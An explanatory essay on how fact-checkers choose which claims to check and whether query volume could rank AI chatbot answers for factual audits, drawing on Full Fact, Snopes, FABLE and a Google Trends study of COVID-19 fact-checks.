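# Using Query Volume to Decide Which AI Answers to Fact-Check First

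## The problem of choosing what to check

Fact-checkers at newsrooms, charities and a few universities test public statements against evidence and publish the results. Since chatbots and search engines began writing their own answers, people have also begun testing those answers for factual accuracy. Both groups have far more material than they can examine, so they need a rule for what to check first. One option is to start with whatever the public asks about most. Researchers have proposed a version of this rule for fact-checking organisations, and it can be applied to AI answers with some changes.

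### Fact-checks and audits

A fact-check begins with something that somebody has said or posted. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (Horta Ribeiro, Zannettou and colleagues, 2021) uses a large set of fact-checks from the COVID-19 pandemic. In one of them, from March 2020, the South African organisation Africa Check looked into a Facebook claim that the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo was turning his hotels into COVID-19 hospitals. The entry has the usual parts: the date, the country, where the claim appeared, a link to the published article, a rating ("False") and a short reason (there was no evidence that Ronaldo's luxury hotels in Portugal were becoming hospitals).

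Many statements are not suitable for fact-checking. Poynter's *How to Fact-Check Politics and the Media*, a primer from an American journalism institute, advises checkers to look for a statement that comes from a source they can link to, contains at least one verifiable fact or figure, and can be shortened without losing its context. Poynter also houses the International Fact-Checking Network, whose members must document their checks well enough for others to replicate the findings.

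An audit of AI answers is a planned check of whether evidence supports the answers of a deployed AI system (one the public already uses). The system's maker or outsiders can carry it out. The auditor picks a question, puts it to the system, saves the answer, separates out the factual statements and looks for evidence on each. This resembles a fact-check but differs in ways that affect the order of work. A politician's speech is public, whereas an AI answer appears on one person's screen, so an outsider usually has to question the system to learn what it tells people. The system may also answer differently the next time, so one test is less conclusive than one check of a speech. A fact-checker publishes a correction and hopes the right people read it, while a maker who finds an error can try to change what every later user will see.

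### How little anyone can check

To miss nothing, staff at Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation based in London, would have to follow dozens of interviews with politicians every day, hours of parliamentary footage, thousands of articles, and millions of social media posts (Full Fact, 2025). They use AI tools to narrow this down. "Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack", an August 2025 Poynter article by Peter Cunliffe-Jones and Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, reports that in July 2025 the tools picked out an average of 240,437 pieces of content a day that Full Fact, or one of a dozen other organisations using the same software, could in principle have checked. Automatic filtering then removed more than 99% of them, including opinions, predictions, repeats and statements too abstract to have much effect. People chose from the several dozen that remained, and Full Fact writes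 at most ten full checks a day.

Ten out of 240,437 is about one in 24,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since much of the larger number is repetition and Full Fact shares the pool with others. But ten is a ceiling, and the usual output is lower. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that Full Fact published just over 750 fact checks and related pieces that year, or about two a day.

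Each check is slow because several people work on it. According to *How we use AI in our editorial work*, every Full Fact check has a human writer and is reviewed by at least two senior colleagues. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries and found that 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, about three quarters had annual budgets under $500,000, and 38.3% cut staff during 2025. Coverage also narrowed that year. For example, the share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%, although the network could not tell whether the reason was shrinking resources or deliberate choice.

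The number of organisations is no longer growing either. In *2026 census*, the yearly count by the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, Ryan (2026) found 437 active fact-checking projects on June 1, 2026, down from 441 at the end of 2025 and a peak of 464 in 2024. They work in 70 languages and 116 countries, an average of fewer than four projects per country. An earlier census by Ryan found that fact-checkers around the world published about 38,000 articles carrying ClaimReview, a tag that helps search engines and apps recognise a fact-check, in the first five months of 2025. That is about 250 a day. Not every organisation uses the tag, so the true output is higher, but probably not by enough to matter here.

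AI systems give far more answers than fact-checkers can check. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If every fact-checker in the world had checked only ChatGPT's replies that year, at their combined rate of 250 a day, they would have covered about one in ten million.

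Most of those messages did not need a fact-checker. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts them into "asking", where the user wants information, "doing", where the user wants a piece of work such as a draft letter, and "expressing", where the user wants neither. Even the "asking" group includes requests for advice that no evidence could settle. But if only one message in a hundred had called for a checkable fact, that would still have been 25 million messages a day, and the world's fact-checkers would have reached one in 100,000 of them.

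The daily count is also out of date and almost certainly too low. ChatGPT had a little over 700 million weekly users when the count was made, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the figure at 1.2 billion in September 2026. At the same number of messages per person, that would mean more than four billion messages a day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people tend to use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it, which would raise the count further.

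Many people now read AI answers without opening a chatbot. Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results for some searches. Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews reach more than 2.5 billion people a month and that Google's conversational AI Mode reaches more than one billion.

AI can do some of the checking. A model's maker can have a second model grade millions of the first one's answers at little cost. People still have to verify some of the grades, because a grader trained on the same web pages may make the same mistakes, and they still have to decide which to check first. Fact-checkers do not expect AI to take over their work soon. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 73% thought that it would play a supporting role over the next three years, and 5.8% thought that it would lead.

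### Six terms and one example

The argument about what to check first depends on distinguishing several quantities that people mix up in everyday speech. A question from family life, with invented numbers, can illustrate all of them.

A *claim* is a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. For example, "Honey is safe for a six-month-old baby" is a false claim. Doctors advise against honey in the first year of life because it can carry spores of the bacterium that causes infant botulism. "Honey is nicer than jam" is not a claim in this sense, so auditors don't need to check it.

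Parents word the question about honey in many ways, so an auditor measuring how common it is must count all the wordings together as one question group. *Query volume* is the number of times people ask a search engine or AI system the question in a given period. Suppose they ask one chatbot 40,000 times a month.

The company that runs the chatbot can in principle look that number up, but outsiders usually have to rely on an *attention signal*, which is any count that helps to estimate public interest in a subject, such as searches, page views or chatbot prompts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Google Trends, a free service that shows how the popularity of a search changes over time and between countries, and mentioned Wikipedia page views as an alternative. Such a signal can be much broader than the question. For example, interest in "honey" also rises when people look for cake recipes.

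An *exposure* is one occasion on which a person sees a given claim or answer. If a father reads the chatbot's reply on Monday and asks again on Friday, that counts as two exposures.

The *error rate* is the share of answers to a question group that contain a material factual error, meaning one that matters to the person who asked. If an auditor asks the chatbot the honey question 200 times and four answers say a six-month-old can have a spoonful, the error rate is 2%. A misspelt name for the bacterium would not count. Multiplying the error rate by the number of questions gives the number of exposures to a wrong answer, which is about 800 a month for 40,000 monthly questions at 2%.

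A claim *spreads* when it passes from one person or account to another. In this example, spread starts when the father tells the baby's grandmother that a little honey is fine, or repeats it in an online parents' group. The people who read the 800 wrong answers might never repeat the claim. It could also circulate in parents' groups for months while hardly anybody asks a chatbot about it.

### Finding errors and estimating how often they occur

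An auditor may want a list of errors to repair or an estimate of how often the system is wrong. A regulator, a customer or the system's maker might use the estimate to decide whether the system is good enough, or whether a new version is better than the old one. Ranking answers by query volume suits the search for errors to repair, but it can ruin the estimate, as a small invented example shows.

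Suppose an AI system answers a million factual queries a day. They cover 100 common questions, each asked by 2,000 people, and 400,000 rare ones, each asked by two. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the system gets each question either right every time or wrong every time.

| | Common questions | Rare questions |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 100 | 400,000 |
| Answers per day | 200,000 | 800,000 |
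| Questions the system gets wrong | 1 | 24,000 |
| Wrong answers per day | 2,000 | 48,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 6% |

The system gives a million answers a day, and 50,000 of them (5%) are wrong. The auditor does not know this and has time to check 100 questions.

Checking the 100 common questions turns up one error, and fixing it prevents 2,000 wrong answers a day. Checking 100 of the rare questions, picked at random, turns up about six errors, but fixing all six prevents only about 12 wrong answers a day. For an auditor who wants to do the most good with 100 checks, the common questions are clearly the better choice here, even though the system answers them more accurately.

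The first audit, though, badly underestimates the system's error rate, giving 1% when the true figure is 5%. Fixing the one faulty answer makes the estimate worse. A second audit of the same 100 questions will find no errors, while the share of the public's questions answered wrongly will have fallen only from 5% to 4.8%. A company that announced a perfect score on its users' 100 most common questions would be telling the truth, but readers who took the score to describe the whole system would be seriously misled.

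To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor would do better to draw 100 answers at random from the day's million. On average, about five would be wrong, which is the right proportion, although a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of uncertainty. The same sample is a poor way to find what most needs repair, because it would include the one faulty common question less than one time in five. Auditors can serve both purposes from one budget if they plan the sampling for both before they start checking.

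The case assumes that the system does worse on rare questions. If it did equally well on rare and common questions, the common ones would give a fair estimate too. An auditor who has looked only at common questions cannot tell which is true.

### The proposal

*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024), a study of tools for fact-checkers, calls prioritisation essential given the volume of potentially false claims online. It treats the value of checking a claim as dependent on many factors, some of them personal to the checker. Query volume is attractive partly because it is a single number that does not depend on who is choosing.

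Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' argument for using search data concerns only fact-checkers. They noted that earlier research had found that fact-checks correct misconceptions, but that the effect fades and does not build up over time. It therefore matters a good deal which claims an organisation checks and when. Search data could help with both decisions. An organisation could wait until a claim had attracted enough attention, since fact-checking an obscure story may only make it better known. It could also review how many of the most popular falsehoods it had covered over a given period.

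Not all of these reasons apply to AI answers. Publicity is mostly not a reason to avoid obscure questions, because an auditor can test them in private without drawing attention to them. The fading of corrections also matters less if the maker can fix the system itself and the fix survives the next update. Looking back at coverage works the same way for AI answers.

Query volume is also a more direct measure of exposure for AI audits than for fact-checkers. When someone types a question about honey into a search engine, the search shows interest in the subject, but not whether the person has seen a false claim about it, let alone believed it. When someone asks a chatbot the same question, it normally replies and the person sees the reply, so query volume is close to a direct count of exposures to the system's answers.

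Under the proposal, an auditor groups the questions people ask, counts how often they ask each one, and checks the most common first. In this simple form, the rule doesn't account for how likely the system is to get a question wrong or how much harm a wrong answer would do. It would put a harmless question with 50,000 askers ahead of the honey question with 40,000.

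## How fact-checkers choose claims

Most fact-checkers follow roughly the same order: they look for doubtful statements, discard those that evidence cannot settle, and decide which of the rest to check. Popularity has some influence on the first step, because widely shared posts are easier to notice. Fact-checkers consider it more deliberately in the last step.

### Finding claims

At Full Fact, one team member follows senior politicians' interviews across different studios each morning, while colleagues on a rota search newspapers, websites and social media. AI tools search transcripts of television, radio and podcasts, and are particularly useful for finding repeats of claims the team has already checked.

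Other organisations start with what is popular. *How We Work*, by the American fact-checking website Lead Stories, says its staff use their own software to find links, images and videos that are quickly gaining likes, views and comments. They also check Google Trends every day for popular searches containing phrases such as "fact check" or "fake news", which they take as a sign that people have doubts about a story.

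Fact-checkers also watch particular people and places where they have found claims worth checking before. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a large British news organisation in late 2021 for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023). Some of the interviewees monitored certain social media channels, for example to see how widely people were sharing fake National Health Service letters about vaccines that had turned up in schools.

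Private messages are harder to monitor because nobody outside an encrypted chat can count how often its members pass on a claim. Fact-checkers in countries where WhatsApp is popular therefore rely partly on readers to send in what they have received.

### Discarding what cannot be checked

A claim can fail at this stage because it lacks what Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, calls checkability or verifiability. The study draws on 40 interviews with fact-checkers and 3,154 of their articles from 2022, across eight countries. Checkability depends on the statement itself, and rules out opinions, predictions and vague remarks such as "a lot of people think guns should be banned", since nobody can say how many people "a lot" is. Verifiability depends on the evidence. A statement about unemployment may be checkable, but a fact-checker can do little with it if the government publishes no reliable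 figures.

Organisations differ in how strictly they apply the second test. Lead Stories accepts claims that somebody could check in theory, even if the evidence is out of reach in practice, and then tells readers that it found no evidence either way. Smaller teams may not have the resources to do this. A Ukrainian fact-checker told researchers that they had asked a large international corporation for comment and got no reply.

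Deciding what the claim is can also take some work. One fact-checker whom Procter and colleagues interviewed was considering a magazine article in which a well-known author had written that vaccines can't stop the coronavirus spreading. The statement was true if it meant that vaccines don't prevent every infection, but false if it meant that they make no difference to the spread. The fact-checker decided from the rest of the article that the author meant the second.

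### Weighing what remains

Full Fact says that its choice among the remaining claims is "not an exact science", but it lists the factors it considers. The first is prominence, so an incorrect claim by the Prime Minister on national radio will usually come before one by a local councillor on local radio. The second is repetition. Full Fact has seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on health service waiting lists with the number of cases, which differs because one patient can be waiting for several treatments. The team has already done the research, so it can correct each new instance with fairly little work.

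The third factor is harm to the public, institutions, particular groups or the democratic process. False claims about vaccines are the obvious case, but Full Fact also mentions political and social falsehoods, such as those that followed the Southport stabbings in England in 2024. Fact-checkers also weigh many smaller considerations, including how wrong the claim is, whether the team could get it corrected, whether it is new or going viral, and whether readers have asked about it.

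An editor at the news organisation studied by Procter and colleagues chose claims by considering spread, severity and amplification. Spread covers how many people are sharing and responding to a claim, and whether it has reached other languages. Severity is the damage the claim could do, which depends partly on who makes it. The editor gave the example of the tennis player Novak Djokovic, whose doubts about COVID-19 vaccines reached followers who were probably not interested in conspiracy theories. Amplification is the risk that a fact-check will make the claim better known.

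The most widespread claims are often not the most potentially harmful. In one case from the same interviews, a television programme said that 90% of people in hospital with COVID-19 were unvaccinated, when the true figure was about 36%. The audience was large, but the potential harm was fairly low because the programme was right that vaccination greatly reduces the risk of hospitalisation. The magazine article about vaccines probably reached fewer people, but it could do more harm because it made a careful argument for a false conclusion. The fact-checkers thought both were worth checking.

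*Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* describes a 2025 survey of 70 organisations, which gives some idea of how common each consideration is.

| Factor | Organisations that consider it |
|---|---|
| The claim could cause specific harm now or soon | 93% |
| It has a large audience | 83% |
| It comes from someone influential | 81% |
| It is feasible to check | 71% |
| It could cause harm in the future | 54% |
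| Readers have asked about it | 47% |
| Which political side it comes from | 26% |

These figures show how many organisations consider each factor, not how much weight they give it. Far fewer organisations consider requests from readers, the listed factor closest to query volume, than consider audience size. Fact-checkers mostly use "popularity" to mean how many people have seen or shared a claim, and only sometimes how many have asked whether it is true.

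### Attempts to make the choice systematic

For *Misinformation as a Harm* (2023), Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 fact-checkers in 15 countries. All 23 said they would prioritise claims that could lead to physical harm, such as a rumour that provokes an attack or bad advice about medicine. They also considered how many people might act on a claim, since a small harm to each person adds up. Few had a fixed method for combining these factors, and they usually settled the order case by case, by talking with colleagues or using their own judgement.

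Interviewees' answers also varied by country. Vaccine hesitancy was a long-standing problem in the United States, for example, while interviewees from India were more worried about rumours targeting religious groups. A single worldwide ranking would miss much of this variation.

Sehat and colleagues turned what they had heard into a questionnaire called FABLE, after its five headings:

- **Fragmentation:** whether the claim damages trust in institutions or between groups
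- **Actionability:** whether it encourages people to do something directly harmful
- **Believability:** whether a particular community is likely to accept it
- **Likelihood of spread:** how many people and places it may reach
- **Exploitativeness:** whether it takes advantage of fear or of a vulnerable group

The questionnaire does not produce a single score, and one fact-checker who reviewed it warned against adding its five results together. Sehat and colleagues compare a post saying that women who take a COVID-19 vaccine cannot get pregnant with one in which a political candidate accuses a rival of sexual assault. Both may spread widely, and neither calls for action. The first may be more believable, while the second may do more damage to trust in elections. An organisation still has to decide which of these differences matters more, as an auditor must when choosing severity weights for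 AI answers.

Only four experts tested FABLE before publication, and Sehat and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a robust evaluation. FABLE is also slow to use at first, which is a serious drawback for people short of time.

Another weakness of interviews is that people may not describe their own habits accurately. For *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, Houjiang Liu and two colleagues watched 16 professional fact-checkers choose from a collection of tweets about COVID-19. The participants used sliders to set how much the software favoured tweets that were verifiable, likely to be false, likely to be harmful, or of interest to the public.

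Beforehand, the fact-checkers had rated all four qualities as important, giving public interest an average of 4.5 out of 5. But on the sliders, which ran from 0 to 1, they gave public interest an average weight of 0.39 over the session, compared with 0.77 for verifiability. Many seemed to work in levels. They first insisted on one quality, usually verifiability, then considered others such as harm and public interest together, and looked at the rest if they had time. Eight participants showed three clear levels, six showed the pattern partially, and two didn't show it. The order also varied, with one participant from India keeping harm and public interest near the maximum and turning to verifiability last.

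This is some evidence that fact-checkers care less about public interest in practice than they say, but it is weaker than it looks because the software measured interest indirectly. It used a tweet's wording to estimate whether the subject was one that tends to interest people, such as health or politics, rather than counting searches or readers. Since every tweet was about COVID-19, that estimate may not have helped much in choosing between them.

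### Predicting harm

If most fact-checkers prioritize harm, they need a way to tell which false claims are likely to cause it, and their instincts may not be very good. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a researcher at the University of Westminster, argues in a 2025 book that most people, including fact-checkers, overestimate how many false claims have serious consequences. After examining 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, he developed a model for distinguishing the dangerous ones from similar claims that did no harm.

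The model in *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) counts only harm that others can objectively verify, such as illness, violence, distorted public policy or damage to a business. Being misinformed or briefly upset is not enough. There must also be evidence that similar claims have caused such harm before. The fact-checker then works through three questions.

The first test is whether believing the claim would leave people with a substantively false understanding. Fact-checkers set aside claims with only minor errors. If a report of an air crash names the wrong type of plane, readers still learn correctly that a plane crashed and how many people died. A report that names the wrong winner of an election meets the test because readers would be wrong about who won.

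The second question is whether enough people believe the claim to cause the harm. The number needed depends on the harm. In 2016, many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, which falsely held that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a pizza restaurant in Washington, D.C. It took only one of them to attack the restaurant. A false claim needs thousands of believers to change the result of an election or to start a boycott that seriously hurts a large company.

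Fact-checkers estimate how many people would have to believe a claim for it to cause harm, then look at how far it has spread and how people have responded to it. If they cannot find good evidence that people believe it, they consider what makes a claim convincing, including whether it is plausible, whether people have heard it repeatedly, and whether people trust its source.

Some claims can do harm even if no one believes them, and the model treats these separately. A false story may distress someone who has lived through a traumatic event, or lure people into clicking a link that installs a computer virus.

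The third question is whether people who believe the claim are able and motivated to act on it, either now or later if they keep hearing it. A false rumour about a shop can lead to violence only if someone who believes it can get to the shop and wants to act on it.

A claim's popularity may matter little when fact-checkers decide what to check. For example, the claim that honey is safe for a six-month-old baby is false, and most parents can easily buy honey, so even one parent who believes it could harm a child. A boycott rumour might be harmless if only one person believed it.

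Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the first trial and found that the process could help organisations focus on the most urgent claims, but this doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. Cunliffe-Jones says that it is difficult to get different people and organisations to apply the criteria consistently, and that independent researchers still need to compare the predictions with what happened. That comparison will be difficult because a successful fact-check may prevent the harm that the model predicted.

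### Whether to wait until a claim is popular

Many fact-checkers leave false claims alone until they have spread, mainly because a fact-check can introduce a claim to people who hadn't seen it. If 200 people have seen a false story and 50,000 read the article correcting it, nearly all of those readers will first hear the story from the fact-checker. Some may remember the story and forget the correction, or look for the original.

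Interviewees told Sehat and colleagues that giving more visibility to a claim with little reach was counterproductive. A South African participant in the slider study said that checking a harmful claim that few people care about might "give it more fuel". Cazzamatta found that a claim must pass thresholds for virality, checkability and verifiability before fact-checkers consider its other qualities.

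While fact-checkers wait for a claim to reach a large audience, people may act on it. A news organisation that Procter and colleagues studied worked for months on an article about ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. A fact-checker there said that the subject crossed the threshold for publication "when people started rushing out to buy it". By then the harm that would have justified an earlier article had probably begun. Requiring a large audience is also unsuitable for claims like Pizzagate, where one believer is enough to cause harm.

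Some fact-checkers make exceptions for claims that are not yet viral. One in India said that a very harmful claim deserved a check even before it went viral, and that a claim that had reached the organisation's WhatsApp tip line was already circulating somewhere. Lead Stories will check claims it considers likely to go viral, based on a sudden rise in engagement or the size of the source's following.

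Neither side has much evidence about how large the publicity effect is. The interviews show that fact-checkers fear it, but none of these studies measured whether an article increased the audience for a false claim. It seems sensible to set a lower popularity threshold when the possible harm is severe, and to separate research from publication. A team can investigate an obscure claim quietly and have an article ready in case the claim spreads. The article's wording may also help. Lead Stories puts its conclusion in the headline and avoids phrasing headlines as questions, because many people will read only the headline.

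### How much attention counts

Popularity may influence fact-checkers more than they intend because it is easy to measure. *What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025) combines interviews with ten fact-checkers in Germany and Austria with an analysis of 9,189 claims linked in published fact-checks. In meetings, staff discussed how relevant a claim was to people's lives, but they had no good way to measure this. Reach was measurable, and it clearly affected what they checked. They often checked material from alternative media only if it had also appeared on social media, where they could count likes and shares.

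Funding has pushed fact-checkers in the same direction. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has paid many organisations to check posts on its platforms. Cazzamatta (2025), in *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators*, studied 860 articles from four European news agencies and found that 88% to 100% of each service's output dealt with online rumours rather than statements by public figures. Interviewees said that a falsehood had to appear on a Meta platform to count towards Meta's programme, however popular it was elsewhere. This pressure may be easing, as the International Fact-Checking Network found that grants replaced Meta as fact-checkers' largest source of revenue in 2025.

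Snopes, an American website that has investigated rumours for more than 25 years, is the organisation that comes closest to ranking claims by query volume. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it checks whatever the most readers are asking about or searching for, without judging whether the subject is important. To find out what that is, its staff count the terms people enter in the site's search engine, read emails and comments, and look at what is trending on Google and social media.

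Snopes and Lead Stories look for signs that people question a claim, rather than checking whatever the public searches for most. People often go to Snopes because they have seen something and wonder whether it is true, and Lead Stories follows searches containing phrases such as "fact check" for the same reason. General popularity is a much poorer guide. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that breaking news stories are often both popular and accurate. Lead Stories willingly leaves true stories alone, however fast they spread.

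Most fact-checkers treat how much attention a claim gets as one criterion among several, and they apply it to claims that somebody already suspects are false. A list of the questions people most often ask a chatbot has not been screened for suspected falsehoods.

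## What search data show about fact-checkers' choices and delays

Fact-checkers say they consider a claim's popularity, but interviews cannot show how many popular claims they miss or how late they check the others. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried to measure both by comparing fact-checks with Google searches. They used 879 fact-checks from 72 countries, published by 81 organisations in 2020 and covering 39 COVID-19 claims.

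### Turning a claim into a count of searches

The fact-checks came from the International Fact-Checking Network's shared database, where organisations often describe the same rumour in different words. The researchers worked out which checks dealt with the same claim, then linked each claim to an entity in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things. For the rumours connecting COVID-19 with 5G mobile networks, the entity was "5G".

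Counting searches by entity combines different wordings and languages. For example, Google counts searches for "Munich population", the German "München" and the Italian "Monaco di Baviera" towards the same entity, Munich (West, 2020, *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*).

Google Trends shows relative search interest, not the number of searches. Google takes a sample of searches, divides those on a subject by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 100. It also rounds them to whole numbers, which can reduce less popular subjects to zero. When West requested figures for five Bavarian towns in 2019, Munich was so far ahead that the small town of Arnstorf scored zero all year. Trends also compared only five subjects at a time, far fewer than 39.

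West's solution was to build a ladder of "anchor" queries, each somewhat less popular than the one above. Suppose one request shows query A peaking at 100 and query B at 20, and a second shows B peaking at 100 and C at 20. C's peak must then be about 4% of A's, although no request compared them directly. To place a new subject on the ladder, the software searches for an anchor of similar popularity. This took about two requests on average for the Bavarian towns. On this scale, Munich was about 2% as popular as "facebook", and Arnstorf about 0.003%. Each step adds some rounding error, so the software also calculates upper and lower limits for its estimates.

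Researchers studying recent events may soon be able to skip this step. Google (2025) announced a service for downloading Trends data on a consistent scale, though in 2026 it was still open only to selected testers. The service goes back only 1,800 days, which no longer reaches 2020, so anyone repeating the study would still need a ladder. They might also get slightly different numbers. *Global interest in vaccines during the COVID‐19 pandemic* notes that Trends values can depend on the day they are collected.

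With every subject in a country on one scale, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated how much extra attention each received in 2020. They used the subject's average search interest in 2019 as a baseline and added up whatever exceeded it:

$$\text{Attention}(i) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{i}\max(v_k - b,\ 0)$$

Here *v* is the search interest in a given week, *b* is the 2019 baseline, and *i* is the last week counted. A week below the baseline counts as zero. To compare countries, the researchers divided the sum by *r*, the average interest in the query "Google" in the same country in 2020.

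For example, suppose a subject has a baseline of 10 and interest over six weeks is 15, 30, 50, 30, 20 and 15 before returning to normal. The excess over the baseline is 5, 20, 40, 20, 10 and 5, which adds up to 100. If the reference query averages 500, the total attention is 100 divided by 500, or 0.2. The real figure for 5G in Canada was about 0.35.

### Which claims fact-checkers chose

The researchers treated each claim in each country as a separate case, since a rumour can be popular in Brazil and unknown in Kenya. Fact-checkers had covered 411 of these cases and had not covered the other 2,217. Total attention averaged 0.168 for the covered cases and 0.097 for the rest, and it was far higher for the few cases that fact-checkers covered many times.

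| Fact-checks of the claim in that country | Cases | Average total attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,217 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 243 | 0.147 |
| 2 to 5 | 137 | 0.157 |
| 6 or more | 31 | 0.38 |

On average, fact-checkers chose claims on more popular subjects. But the most popular claim a country's fact-checkers covered drew, on average, about 44% less attention than the most popular claim they did not cover. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues saw this as part of a disconnect between fact-checking and what the public was searching for.

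Much of that gap could be chance. With 411 cases across 72 countries, the average country had checked fewer than six of the 39 claims. If fact-checkers had picked six at random, they would have included the most popular claim only about 15% of the time, so in most countries the top unchecked claim would have been more popular than the top checked one. If attention also followed an exponential distribution, in which most claims get a little and a few get a lot, random picking would leave the top checked claim roughly 40% behind. The real distribution may differ, but the 44% gap is poor evidence that fact-checkers neglect popular claims.

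The 13 countries where fact-checkers covered at least ten of the claims are more informative. There, the most popular checked claims drew more attention than the most popular unchecked ones, even though a country with ten checked claims has 29 unchecked ones that could have been more popular. Fact-checkers in these countries covered an average of six of their country's ten most popular claims, from four in Kenya to eight in Brazil. Picking ten claims at random would have covered only two or three of the top ten. Even so, fact-checkers in five of the 13 countries covered half or fewer of the top ten. Some of these gaps may have been deliberate, since a popular claim can be harmless or impossible to verify.

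Fact-checkers may have covered some of these "unchecked" claims in the autumn, since the fact-checks in the dataset end in July 2020. The list of claims also comes from published fact-checks, so it contains no falsehood that every organisation missed.

The list is also a small selection. *Data deficits*, a 2020 report by the misinformation non-profit First Draft, drew 7,787 fact-checks from the same database for the first half of that year. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used about a ninth as many. Their method needs a claim with a recognisable, searchable subject, such as a technology, a food or a named person, so it is less suitable for a rumour such as "the hospitals are secretly empty".

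### When the first fact-check appeared

To measure delay, the researchers divided the attention a claim had received by a given date by the total it would receive by the end of the year. This is the claim's relative attention. Using the six-week example from earlier:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches above baseline | 5 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
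| Relative attention at the end of the week | 5% | 25% | 65% | 85% | 95% | 100% |

A fact-check published at the end of week two comes after 25% of the searches have happened, and one published a week later comes after 65%. A week's delay matters much less near the end, because only the last 5% of searches happen between the end of week five and the end of week six.

On average, a country's first fact-check of a claim came when the claim had received 35% of its attention for the year. In Brazil, fact-checkers first dealt with 5G on May 8, 2020, at 21%. Later checks of the same claim came at higher percentages, with the seventh at about 50%. How early fact-checkers acted varied significantly by claim but not by country. Among claims checked in at least ten countries, the average ranged from 15.9% for the claim that coffee cures the coronavirus to 70.6% for the claim that the authorities had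 arrested a Harvard professor, Charles Lieber, for creating it.

The average of 35% is probably too low, which makes fact-checkers look quicker than they were. The fact-checks stop in July but the search data run to December, so any later interest in a subject lowers the percentage for earlier checks. If the subject in the table attracted another 60 searches in the autumn for an unrelated reason, the figure for the check after week three would fall from 65% to 41%, even though the check came no sooner.

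Errors in the database may push the figure in the same direction. First Draft examined 50 fact-checks and found that six had the wrong publication date, three of them by ten days or more. The usual mistake was entering the date the claim appeared instead of the date of the fact-check, which makes the fact-checker look faster. Most entries were unaffected, but a few weeks matter when a rumour is spreading.

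Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that claims with more total attention tended to get their first check at a lower percentage of that attention (a correlation of −0.62). The formula could produce this pattern by itself, even if fact-checkers moved no faster on the biggest stories. Suppose fact-checkers check two claims when each has received 30 units of attention. If one claim ends the year at 60 units and the other at 300, their checks came at 50% and 10%, although fact-checkers treated the claims identically.

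Fact-checkers cannot calculate relative attention when they are choosing what to check, because it depends on future searches. At the end of week two, a fact-checker would see weekly counts of 5 and 20 but would not know whether interest in the claim was a quarter of the way through its course or almost over. The measure is useful for reviewing past work, but an organisation deciding what to check today has only the count so far, how quickly it is growing, and its own judgement.

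### Searches with other causes

The formula treats every search above the 2019 baseline as a result of the false claim, which is a poor assumption for broad subjects. People searched for "5G" in 2020 because of conspiracy theories, but also because they wanted a new phone, and Apple released its first 5G iPhones that October. While false claims circulated that alcohol protected against the virus, other people were looking up hand sanitiser or ordering wine during lockdown. Searches for a named person can also be misleading. The authorities arrested Lieber in January 2020 on charges of lying about his links with China, which alone would have led many people to search for him before any fact-checker had a rumour to correct.

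Broad subjects also score higher because of ordinary fluctuations. Suppose a subject's searches alternate between 90 and 110 a week in both 2019 and 2020. Interest has not changed, but the formula adds the ten searches above average in every high week and ignores the low weeks, so by December it shows an excess of 260. A subject with the same pattern and a tenth of the searches would show 26. If fact-checkers tended to choose claims about broad subjects, their choices would look more popular than they were.

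The researchers acknowledged that searches can rise for reasons unrelated to misinformation. They found that replacing the 2019 average with a more sophisticated forecast made little difference, but neither method can predict events such as the release of a new phone or an arrest.

News coverage is another likely cause. *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* (Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues, 2026) compared American news stories and searches about three drugs from 2019 to 2022. For each standard unit of extra coverage, same-day searches were 21.3% higher for hydroxychloroquine and 18.3% higher for ivermectin, two drugs that many people wrongly believed worked. They were also 12.8% higher for remdesivir, which the American regulator approved for hospital patients after trials had shown a moderate benefit. These results show that interest in a treatment rises whether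 or not the treatment works. The effect of searches on later coverage was much weaker. This doesn't prove that coverage caused the searches, because both may have been reactions to the same events.

*The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) compares visits to related pages in the week before and the week after someone created a hoax article. Interest tended to come before the hoax, more so than for genuine articles created at about the same time. In such cases, the surge in interest may have encouraged someone to invent the false claim. If so, a formula that treats the surge as a result of the claim reverses cause and effect.

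### Later measurements

More recent studies have mostly measured attention by counting posts or articles instead of searches. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, also compiled their list of claims without drawing on fact-checks. They started with 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that researchers had found on Twitter, now X, around the 2022 American midterm elections, and then found fact-checks for 63 of them, or 47%.

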